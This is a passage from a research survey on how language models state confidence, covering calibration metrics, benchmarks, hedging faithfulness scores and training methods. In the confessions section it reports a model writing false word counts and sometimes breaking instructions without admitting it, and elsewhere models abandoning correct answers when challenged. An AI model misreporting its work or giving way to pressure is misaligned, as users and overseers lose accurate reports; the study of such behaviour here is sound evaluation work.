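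The format in which a model states its confidence can greatly change the result. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it used a numerical scale that ended at 5. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, compared five numerical scales across seven models and found that ratings from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than ratings from 0 to 100. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means the ratings use all the available information.

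### Scoring the numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, with the sum running over all groups b

Here n(b) is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The Brier score works on single answers instead:

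Brier = (1/N) Σ (p(i) − y(i))², with the sum running over all N answers

p(i) is the stated probability for answer i, and y(i) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures. The table applies them to ten answers, six of them right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
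| 80% for each right answer, 30% for each wrong one | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |

Only the confidences in the last row could be used to decide which answers to hedge, yet their ECE is almost as bad as that of a constant 90%. The constant 60% gets a perfect ECE even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The last row gets the best Brier score, but a model can improve that score just by switching from one constant to a better one, so a study should also report AUROC.

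The Brier score has the advantage that a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of p gives an expected score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which equals 0.24 + (p − 0.6)². This is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0.6. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some evaluations reward a model for overstating its confidence. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) adds the model's stated confidence to its score for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of x earns 0.6x − 0.4x, or 0.2x, on average, so it scores best by stating 100. The same is true for any chance above 50%.

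### From early studies to Confidence Bench

Training models to express uncertainty in words goes back to Lin and colleagues in 2022, whom Finlay and colleagues cite for the idea. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked models directly for their confidence and found that those trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* notes that the stated numbers were still too high under a plain request. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that most stated values fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues also reduced the calibration error by asking for several guesses, each with its own probability.

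Confidence Bench shows how much the better models have improved. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and a volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

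| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

A random guesser who always states 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress, but its Brier score differs from that of Claude Opus 4.6 only after the third decimal place, well within the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that a model's accuracy doesn't determine its calibration, because it was as accurate as the volunteer but had a much worse Brier score.

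On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give 25% as their confidence, even though they were right far more often than that. They can therefore give low numbers when low confidence is obviously appropriate. The explanation of what 25, 50 and 100 mean may have helped, and users don't normally provide one.

### Why the numbers bunch near the top

With a plainer prompt and more familiar questions, most models use only a few high numbers. Dai and Wang prompted six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, in 42.1% of cases, and 85% of those answers were right.

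Part of the cause seems to be that models tend to write certain numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. The models also kept giving round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. Post-training probably adds to the problem, since it tends to make models more overconfident.

Models also state higher confidence in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers either as the model's or as the user's. On school maths problems, Qwen3 4B's stated confidence was ten points higher on average when the answer appeared as its own. Across models, the stated confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question added up to more than 100%, although only one option can be right.

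Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause inside two models with three billion parameters. They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced each with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases the rating dropped, so the model had been more confident in the wrong answer than in the correct one. They then traced which components accounted for the difference. Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases.

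Adjusting the components responsible cut expected calibration error (ECE) on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. But an overconfident model would also get a better ECE if it lowered all its stated confidences by the same amount, so the drop doesn't show that the adjusted confidences separate right from wrong answers any better.

Stated confidence scores can be informative even when they cluster near the top of the scale. In Dai and Wang's test, small differences between such scores carried enough information to give AUROCs from 0.74 for the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. An auditor should therefore compare a score with the model's usual scores. If those are nearly always 95 or more, an 80 may be a clear sign of doubt.

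### Training models to use lower numbers

Developers can reward a model for stating accurate confidence. One common reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with confidence 0.9 scores −0.81, while the same answer at 0.3 scores −0.09.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model this way on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A model with the same accuracy that stated 35.8% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model must have done more than lower its stated confidence across all answers.

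*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from the same reward on maths. The researchers first sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high even on wrong answers. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

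Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces. In their analysis, training pushes the model towards or away from a number in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If a model gives 40 in one response out of 100, training barely affects that option, even when 40 would earn the most reward. The model can reduce its average error by lowering its stated confidence from 95 to 85 on every answer, without learning which answers should get 40.

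Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model practices using the whole scale. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy remained comparable.

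Some of this may be a new ability, as with capability self-assessment. But when Guo and colleagues compared their model's internal states before and after training, they found signs that training had sharpened an existing confidence-related pattern.

### Forecasting success on a task

An AI agent that writes software or runs commands needs an estimate of its chance of success before it starts. Asking for that estimate works on any chat model and, unlike P(IK), requires no extra training.

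Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one to the next.

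In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for a solved task, lost a dollar for a failed one, and could decline any offer. The tasks were hard enough that it would fail half of them. Even after seeing their failures, all the models kept predicting success rates above 50%. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, still made money because they learned to decline more offers, so their decisions reflected the risk better than their predictions did.

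Recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. Barkan and colleagues also found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested grew more overconfident as they progressed through long programming tasks.

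Yang and colleagues' study of capability self-assessment showed that training can improve a model's forecasts of its own ability, but can also damage that ability. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to output only "solve" or "delegate" for maths problems, its performance on the problems fell to 13.3% of the original level. Reinforcement learning left that performance intact.

One of their fine-tuned models also illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination. Overall, it attempted about as many problems (82.4%) as it could solve (81.8%). But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting them all.

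### Confessions and factual errors

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of self-report, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking learned to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer.

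In one example, a user asks for sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences although the counts are wrong, then admits in its confession that it failed. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. As worded, that is a share of all responses, including those with no fault. If half the responses were faulty, the model would have failed to confess in about one in eleven of those.

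It is less clear that such a model would report factual errors. The tests included hallucinations, but the post gives no separate figure for them. OpenAI says almost all the missed faults occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. A wrong date that the model has learned as a fact would be an example of the second case. If the model was unsure of the date, it might list it among the uncertainties in its confession, which would be evidence that it could have hedged.

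### Asking after a flat answer

Suppose a user asks when the town's bridge opened, and the model answers "1912" without hedging. The auditor then asks for the probability that this is right, and the model gives 40%. The auditor's question added no information about the bridge, so the model must have produced the estimate from what it already had. The original question also allowed a hedged answer, so the unhedged "1912" appears to have been an avoidable failure.

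The test is much less informative when the model states high confidence. GPT-5.2 most often states 95%, and about 15% of the answers it gives that rating are wrong, so a 95% rating can't excuse a wrong answer stated without a hedge. A 40% rating is more informative because the model tends to rate its own answers highly.

#### What a low number measures

A low confidence rating may be a better guide to what the model would do than to whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning and rate their confidence. Each model was later shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.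 They were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, with a typical AUROC 13 points higher than for correctness when the ratings were phrases and 20 points higher when they were numbers.

This makes low stated confidence weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, but stronger evidence that the wording was too confident. A model that says 40% is more likely to withhold the answer when given the option, so its unhedged wording was inconsistent with its later behaviour. The auditor still has to check that answers with low stated confidence are generally wrong more often.

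#### Does asking create the doubt?

The main objection to the test is that asking for the model's confidence may lower it. People rarely question an answer they are happy with, and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that models treat a question such as "Are you sure?" as a hint that the answer is wrong. If so, the 40% would be a response to the auditor's question.

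Saadat and Nemzer found strong reactions of this kind when they gave four models 200 reasoning and maths questions and challenged every answer in two separate follow-ups. The table shows how many correct answers each model changed to a wrong one.

| Model | Correct at first | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
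| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half its correct answers after a mild question and corrected only six wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern for short factual answers. Challenges that gave no reason led models to abandon correct answers, but neither challenges nor asking again led them to correct wrong ones. Backing down after "Are you sure?" is therefore poor evidence that the model doubted its original answer when it gave it.

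Asking neutrally for a confidence number seems to work differently from asking "Are you sure?" In a third follow-up, Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence from 1 to 100, and GPT-5.2 averaged 42.7 points per question on their scale. To get that score, it must have averaged about 71 on its wrong answers if it gave 100 to every correct one. If it gave the correct answers less than 100, the gap must have been wider. So the model that collapsed under "Are you sure?" rated its correct answers at least 29 points higher, on average, than its wrong ones. If the neutral request had simply created doubt, confidence should have fallen equally for right and wrong answers.

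There is also evidence that some of the confidence exists before the model is asked to state it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the hidden state at the line break straight after the answer, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. A language model processes text in order, so this state can't contain information about a request that comes later. When they replaced it with the state from a question where the model had reported low confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Replacing it with a high-confidence state raised the stated confidence.

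If larger commercial models work the same way, the model could have used this information to add "but I'm not certain" after its answer, even if the information came too late to put "I think" before it. But when the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored this one state, they recovered only part of the original confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms contribute, so the request could still change the final number.

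#### Controls

The most useful control is to ask the same question about unhedged answers that are known to be right, from the same model and on questions of similar difficulty. For example, an auditor might collect 50 right and 50 wrong answers (these counts are invented). If the model gives 40% or less to three of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, low numbers are nearly seven times as common for wrong answers, and the 40% for the bridge is a usable sign of error. If it gives 40% or less to 18 of the right answers, the question itself is probably causing much of the doubt.

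The prompt's wording should be neutral and the same throughout. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. Tone can therefore distort the comparison in either direction, since a challenge may make a model back down while a critical remark may make it report more confidence.

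The auditor can also ask for the answer and a confidence figure together in a fresh conversation, so that the request can't look like a complaint about an earlier answer. In the same study, asking for confidence did not change accuracy. If the model again answers "1912" and gives about 40%, the low confidence doesn't depend on being asked in a follow-up.

Finally, the auditor can replace "1912" with other years and ask the model to rate each one. If 1912 gets 40% and every other year gets 5%, the model clearly prefers its answer but isn't sure of it. If they all get 40%, the model may just be repeating a number it often gives, and the auditor should rely on sampling instead.

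## Comparing how firmly an answer is worded with how uncertain the model is

If a model is asked when a bridge opened and answers "1912" in only four of ten samples, an auditor can tell that the model was uncertain, but not whether the answer the user saw expressed that uncertainty. "The bridge opened in 1912" and "It may have opened in 1912, but I'm not sure" would both get a sampling agreement of 0.4, because they give the same year. The auditor therefore also has to measure how firmly the answer is worded, preferably on the same scale from 0 to 1.

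### Scoring the wording

The simplest approach is to record whether an answer contains a hedge, but that puts "I'm almost sure" in the same category as "I have no idea". Yona and colleagues (2024) instead scored decisiveness, the probability a reader would give a claim from its wording alone. The reader must ignore what they know about the subject, so "The capital of Peru is Paris" is highly decisive even though it is false.

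The researchers prompted Gemini Ultra to list each claim in an answer and score how likely the claim seems from the wording. In one of the prompt's examples, a claim that follows "I think" gets 0.8. Replies that decline to answer contain no claims, so the researchers left them out of their averages.

To check the scores, they took 100 model answers and added a phrase such as "highly likely" to each. The judge's average score for each phrase generally matched the probability that people in an earlier survey said it conveys.

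Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, later added hedges to 300 answers in the same way, but found that the 2024 method's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings. A new prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge reached 0.67. Gemini Ultra is not among the seven judges they list, so the low figure may partly reflect a change of judge. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, reached 0.88 on short texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge and its prompt clearly matter, so an auditor should first test both on phrases with known human ratings.

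Readers also differ in how they interpret the same phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore models perceived confidence as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading, and for a given mean, a larger sum α + β indicates closer agreement among readers. With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.12 if the sum is 10 but 0.28 if it is 1. When the sum is 1, most readers take the claim as nearly certain while a few dismiss it, so few readings are close to the average. For borderline phrases, an auditor should collect several readings and look at their spread.

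Yeh and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", but they compare perceived confidence with whether the answer was right. The score described next compares perceived confidence with the model's own uncertainty.

### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues define the faithfulness of an answer as

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|, with the sum running over the answer's n claims

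Confidence here is sampling agreement. Suppose the judge gives "The bridge opened in 1912" a decisiveness of 0.95 and the agreement is 0.4. The gap is then 0.55 and the faithfulness is 0.45. Adding "I think" would lower the decisiveness to about 0.8 and the gap to about 0.4. A hedge that readers take to mean 40% confidence would close the gap.

Averaging over claims can hide a serious mismatch. If the same answer also names the river, with decisiveness and agreement both at 0.95, the average gap falls to 0.275 and faithfulness rises to 0.725, even though the year is as misleading as before. An auditor judging one error should use the gap for that claim alone.

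Yona and colleagues argue that a model's wording should match its own uncertainty, not its accuracy. They imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it. A strong hedge might match the model's accuracy on such claims but would misreport its confidence. The drawback of their standard is that the same model gets a perfect score for stating the falsehood firmly.

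### Averaging over confidence levels

The average faithfulness over a set of questions depends heavily on how easy the questions are. If every claim has a decisiveness of 1, the faithfulness of each answer equals its agreement. On easy questions with an average agreement of 0.9, a model would score 0.9 without ever hedging.

Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They average the faithfulness within each group, then average the ten results to get the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest group and 0.95 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5.

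The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues describes 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence, but that isn't true of all such wording. If every claim has the same decisiveness d, the formula gives

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

This score is 0.5 when d is 1. A model that put "I think" before every claim, giving a constant decisiveness of 0.8, would score 0.66, and one that worded every claim as equally likely to be true or false would score 0.75. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that the model hedges more, without being any better at choosing which claims to hedge.

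Wording unrelated to the model's confidence can't average more than 0.75, so a higher score is evidence that the hedges track uncertainty. If the score is below 0.75, a study also needs to report how strongly decisiveness and confidence are correlated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* makes a similar recommendation, because the confidence a model expresses in words can rise and fall with its internal confidence and still be too high throughout.

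### What the 2024 tests found

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 932 questions each from PopQA and Natural Questions. PopQA asks about people and works, many of them obscure, and Natural Questions contains real search queries. The table shows the range of cMFG scores across the five models.

| Prompt | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
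| Give a less specific answer if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the plain prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their samples often conflicted. Gemini Ultra got the best result, 0.70, when the prompt asked it to hedge, but adding examples lowered its result to 0.53. In two of the best-performing combinations, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, so the models often hedged answers they would have repeated if sampled again and stated uncertain ones without hedging.

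These models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the leading models of the time at 0.5 to 0.7.

### Better prompts

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets that included maths, science and common sense. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several prompts for each dataset raised the range to 0.50–0.62, still below the score a model would get by writing "I think" before everything. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

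They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions, which told a model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedging language. They also tested versions without the part about sensing uncertainty. This table shows the cMFG on PopQA, with a range where GPT-4o's and Claude's instructions gave different results.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges | Examples and self-awareness |
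|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Liu and colleagues call the self-awareness part crucial, but for most of these models the examples of hedges account for more of the gain. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed. This is a useful improvement for a change that only requires a system prompt. But none of the scores in the table exceeds 0.75, so the scores alone don't show that the models hedged on the right answers.

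The confidence estimates are also open to question, because the 20 comparison answers came from beam search instead of random draws.

### Training on the model's own disagreements

Fine-tuning has produced stronger evidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They calculated their confidence in each answer from how many of the other nine contradicted it, then looked up a phrase for that confidence. "Likely", for example, covers 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. Another language model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the rewritten answers, without using an answer key at any step.

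| Model | Plain question | Request to hedge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Both OLMo models scored above 0.75, so their hedges must have tracked their uncertainty to some extent. The larger one also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, although its training questions came only from PopQA. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The effect also held with random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

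The judge, GPT-5, scored decisiveness with the same table of phrases that the training used. Psycholinguistic research supports that table, but the test doesn't show that ordinary readers would interpret the trained model's answers as intended.

Some of those answers would probably confuse readers. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. The wording matches the model's confidence, but it reads as a denial rather than an uncertain answer. About 54% of the larger OLMo model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". In the bridge example, the correct year has an agreement of 0.3, so the table would produce "It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1915". When agreement is that low, "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 1915" would serve the reader better.

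Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. It teaches the model to report disagreement among its answers, so the model will still present an error as "certain" if the same error appears in every sample.

### Whether a model's phrases have meanings of their own

A model might use "perhaps" for answers it would almost always repeat. Readers would misunderstand it, but someone who knew its habits could still learn about its uncertainty from its hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase a model used at least ten times, they averaged the sampling agreement of the sentences that contained it. They counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase too.

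The averages were fairly stable within a dataset. Their typical error in predicting agreement on new questions of the same kind was 0.08 to 0.16. On other datasets it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so the same phrase may signal different levels of confidence in trivia and maths.

The phrases also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their averages was only 8% to 29% of the mean. If the mean were 0.7 and the standard deviation 20% of that, most phrases would average between about 0.56 and 0.84. Liu and Cohan reject the explanation that the models were confident throughout, because agreement on most tasks ranged from 0 to 1. But a few uncertain answers are enough to produce that range, so consistent confidence may still explain some of the result in the strongest models.

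Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but this similarity depended largely on the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Leaving out unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these models, the presence of a hedge seems to carry more information than its wording.

Liu and Cohan also tried the self-awareness instructions from *MetaFaith* on four models. The phrases became even harder to tell apart, and for Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the mean. This supports the suspicion that the instructions raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more, without making their choice of hedge more informative.

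### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models often question themselves in writing before they answer, which could make them look better at expressing doubt. Gani and colleagues scored the decisiveness of individual reasoning steps in seven models on maths, science, law and other difficult subjects. They compared these scores with three estimates of confidence, based on token probabilities, token probabilities combined with hidden states, and sampling. For the sampling estimate, they kept the question and all earlier steps fixed, generated ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

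The three confidence estimates gave different results for the same reasoning. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from sampling. Whether a researcher finds a model's hedges faithful can therefore depend on which confidence measure they chose.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness dropped from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated partly from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same way, so training had made both models sound more hesitant without making them less confident. Prompts that had helped ordinary models, including the self-awareness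 instructions, left faithfulness almost unchanged.

These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of confidence each model showed. If that range were 0.6 to 1, a model that always sounded certain would get 0.8 instead of 0.5. The study also measured the reasoning, not the final answer. A user may see only the answer "1912", so an auditor shouldn't count a "maybe" in hidden reasoning as a hedge, although it may be evidence that the model had doubts.

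### How the avoidable-failure test differs

Faithfulness penalizes a gap between decisiveness and confidence in either direction, whether the answer is right or wrong. The test for an avoidable failure checks only for missing hedges on wrong answers, so it uses the gap only when decisiveness is higher than confidence. The numbers in this table are invented, except the agreement for the two bridge years.

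| Answer | Decisiveness | Agreement | Faithfulness | Avoidable failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1912" (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes, if the task allowed a hedge |
| "Possibly 1912, but I'm not sure" (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | No, the answer is hedged |
| "The bridge opened in 1915" (right) | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.35 | No, the answer is right |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps Paris" (right) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | No, the hedge was needless |
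| A flat wrong answer that every sample repeats | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | Not on this evidence |

The unhedged "1915" has the lowest faithfulness in the table, but it misled nobody because it happened to be correct. The model omitted a hedge there just as it did with "1912", and only chance in sampling made one answer right and the other wrong. Faithfulness is therefore the better measure of how a model generally words its answers, while the one-sided test is better for investigating a particular error. A model could pass the one-sided test by hedging every answer, so an evaluation of a whole model should also count unnecessary hedges.

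Neither measure finds fault with the answer in the last row, which on this evidence is an honest mistake.

### Disclaimers, misplaced hedges and vaguer answers

Some answers contain cautious language that doesn't alert the reader to the error. In the 2024 tests, a model that was asked to hedge began its answer about Mexico's last World Cup quarter-final with "As of my last update". That is a sensible caution for a question about the most recent occasion, because newer events may have made the answer out of date. It wouldn't tell a reader that the model was unsure which year a bridge opened. A notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes is even less informative, because it can't help a reader decide which replies to check.

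An auditor can check how the model words answers that all its samples support. If the same disclaimer appears in those answers, the auditor should remove it before scoring decisiveness and treat the answer as unhedged.

A hedge can also be attached to the wrong claim. When Eikema and colleagues asked the untrained OLMo 2 13B for the director of *Anything Else*, it named Woody Allen but was "uncertain if he was the sole director". The main claim was unhedged, though correct. If a model gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening and adds that it isn't sure who designed the bridge, the wrong year is still unhedged. Scoring each claim separately detects this, whereas scoring whole sentences, as Liu and Cohan did, would credit the hedge to both claims.

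An answer can also express doubt by offering alternatives, without any hedging phrase. Yona and colleagues gave their judge an example answer that places an event in "either the first or second episode", with each episode scored at 0.5. An auditor should also check the pair as a single claim, because the answer firmly rules out everything else. "Either 1912 or 1915" fits seven of the ten bridge samples and is true, while "either 1912 or 1921" fits six and is false. The second answer also needed a "probably", because offering two years hedges each year but not the pair.

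A model may instead give less detail when it is uncertain. In the earlier bridge example, "the 1910s" is true and needs little hedging. An unhedged "the 1920s" is wrong, though, and only two of the ten samples support it, so the model should have hedged even though it gave less detail.

Prompting for less specific answers left cMFG at 0.51 to 0.54 in the 2024 tests. Such prompting can improve faithfulness without raising cMFG, because cMFG gives every confidence level equal weight. The score doesn't rise when a model replaces claims it would often contradict with broader ones that it wouldn't. If the model always sounds certain, it scores 0.5 however much detail it leaves out. The simple average of faithfulness would show the improvement, because firm wording suits a claim that nearly every sample supports.

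## Wrong answers that stay the same across samples

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near-certain error. When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B answered "Saskatoon" with a length-adjusted probability of 0.987. If ten more samples also name Saskatoon, the answer's sampling agreement is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0. A correct answer that the model always repeats gets the same scores, so no threshold on either measure can flag Saskatoon without flagging that correct answer too.

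Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit by claiming to detect only arbitrary errors.

The damage to a whole set of questions depends on how many errors are stable. Let s be the share of wrong answers that every sample repeats, and r the share of correct answers that every sample repeats. A stable wrong answer ties with every stable correct answer and looks less doubtful than all the other correct answers. Even if semantic entropy ranks everything else perfectly, it can't do better than

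maximum AUROC = 1 − s(1 − r/2)

Suppose 80% of correct answers are stable (an invented figure). The ceiling is 0.93 if 12% of errors are stable, and 0.70 if half of them are. If every answer is stable, right or wrong, the ceiling is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### How common stable errors are

In a pilot experiment from July 2026, LLaMA3-8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The share that agreed in meaning may be higher, because a count of identical wording would miss errors repeated in different words.

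Huang and colleagues provide a second estimate, based on probability. They gave 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to the post-trained version of each. All the models were open. They counted an answer as near-certain if its length-adjusted probability was at least 0.95. By their main counts, between 5% and 16% of the post-trained models' wrong answers were near-certain, compared with 1% or less for the base models.

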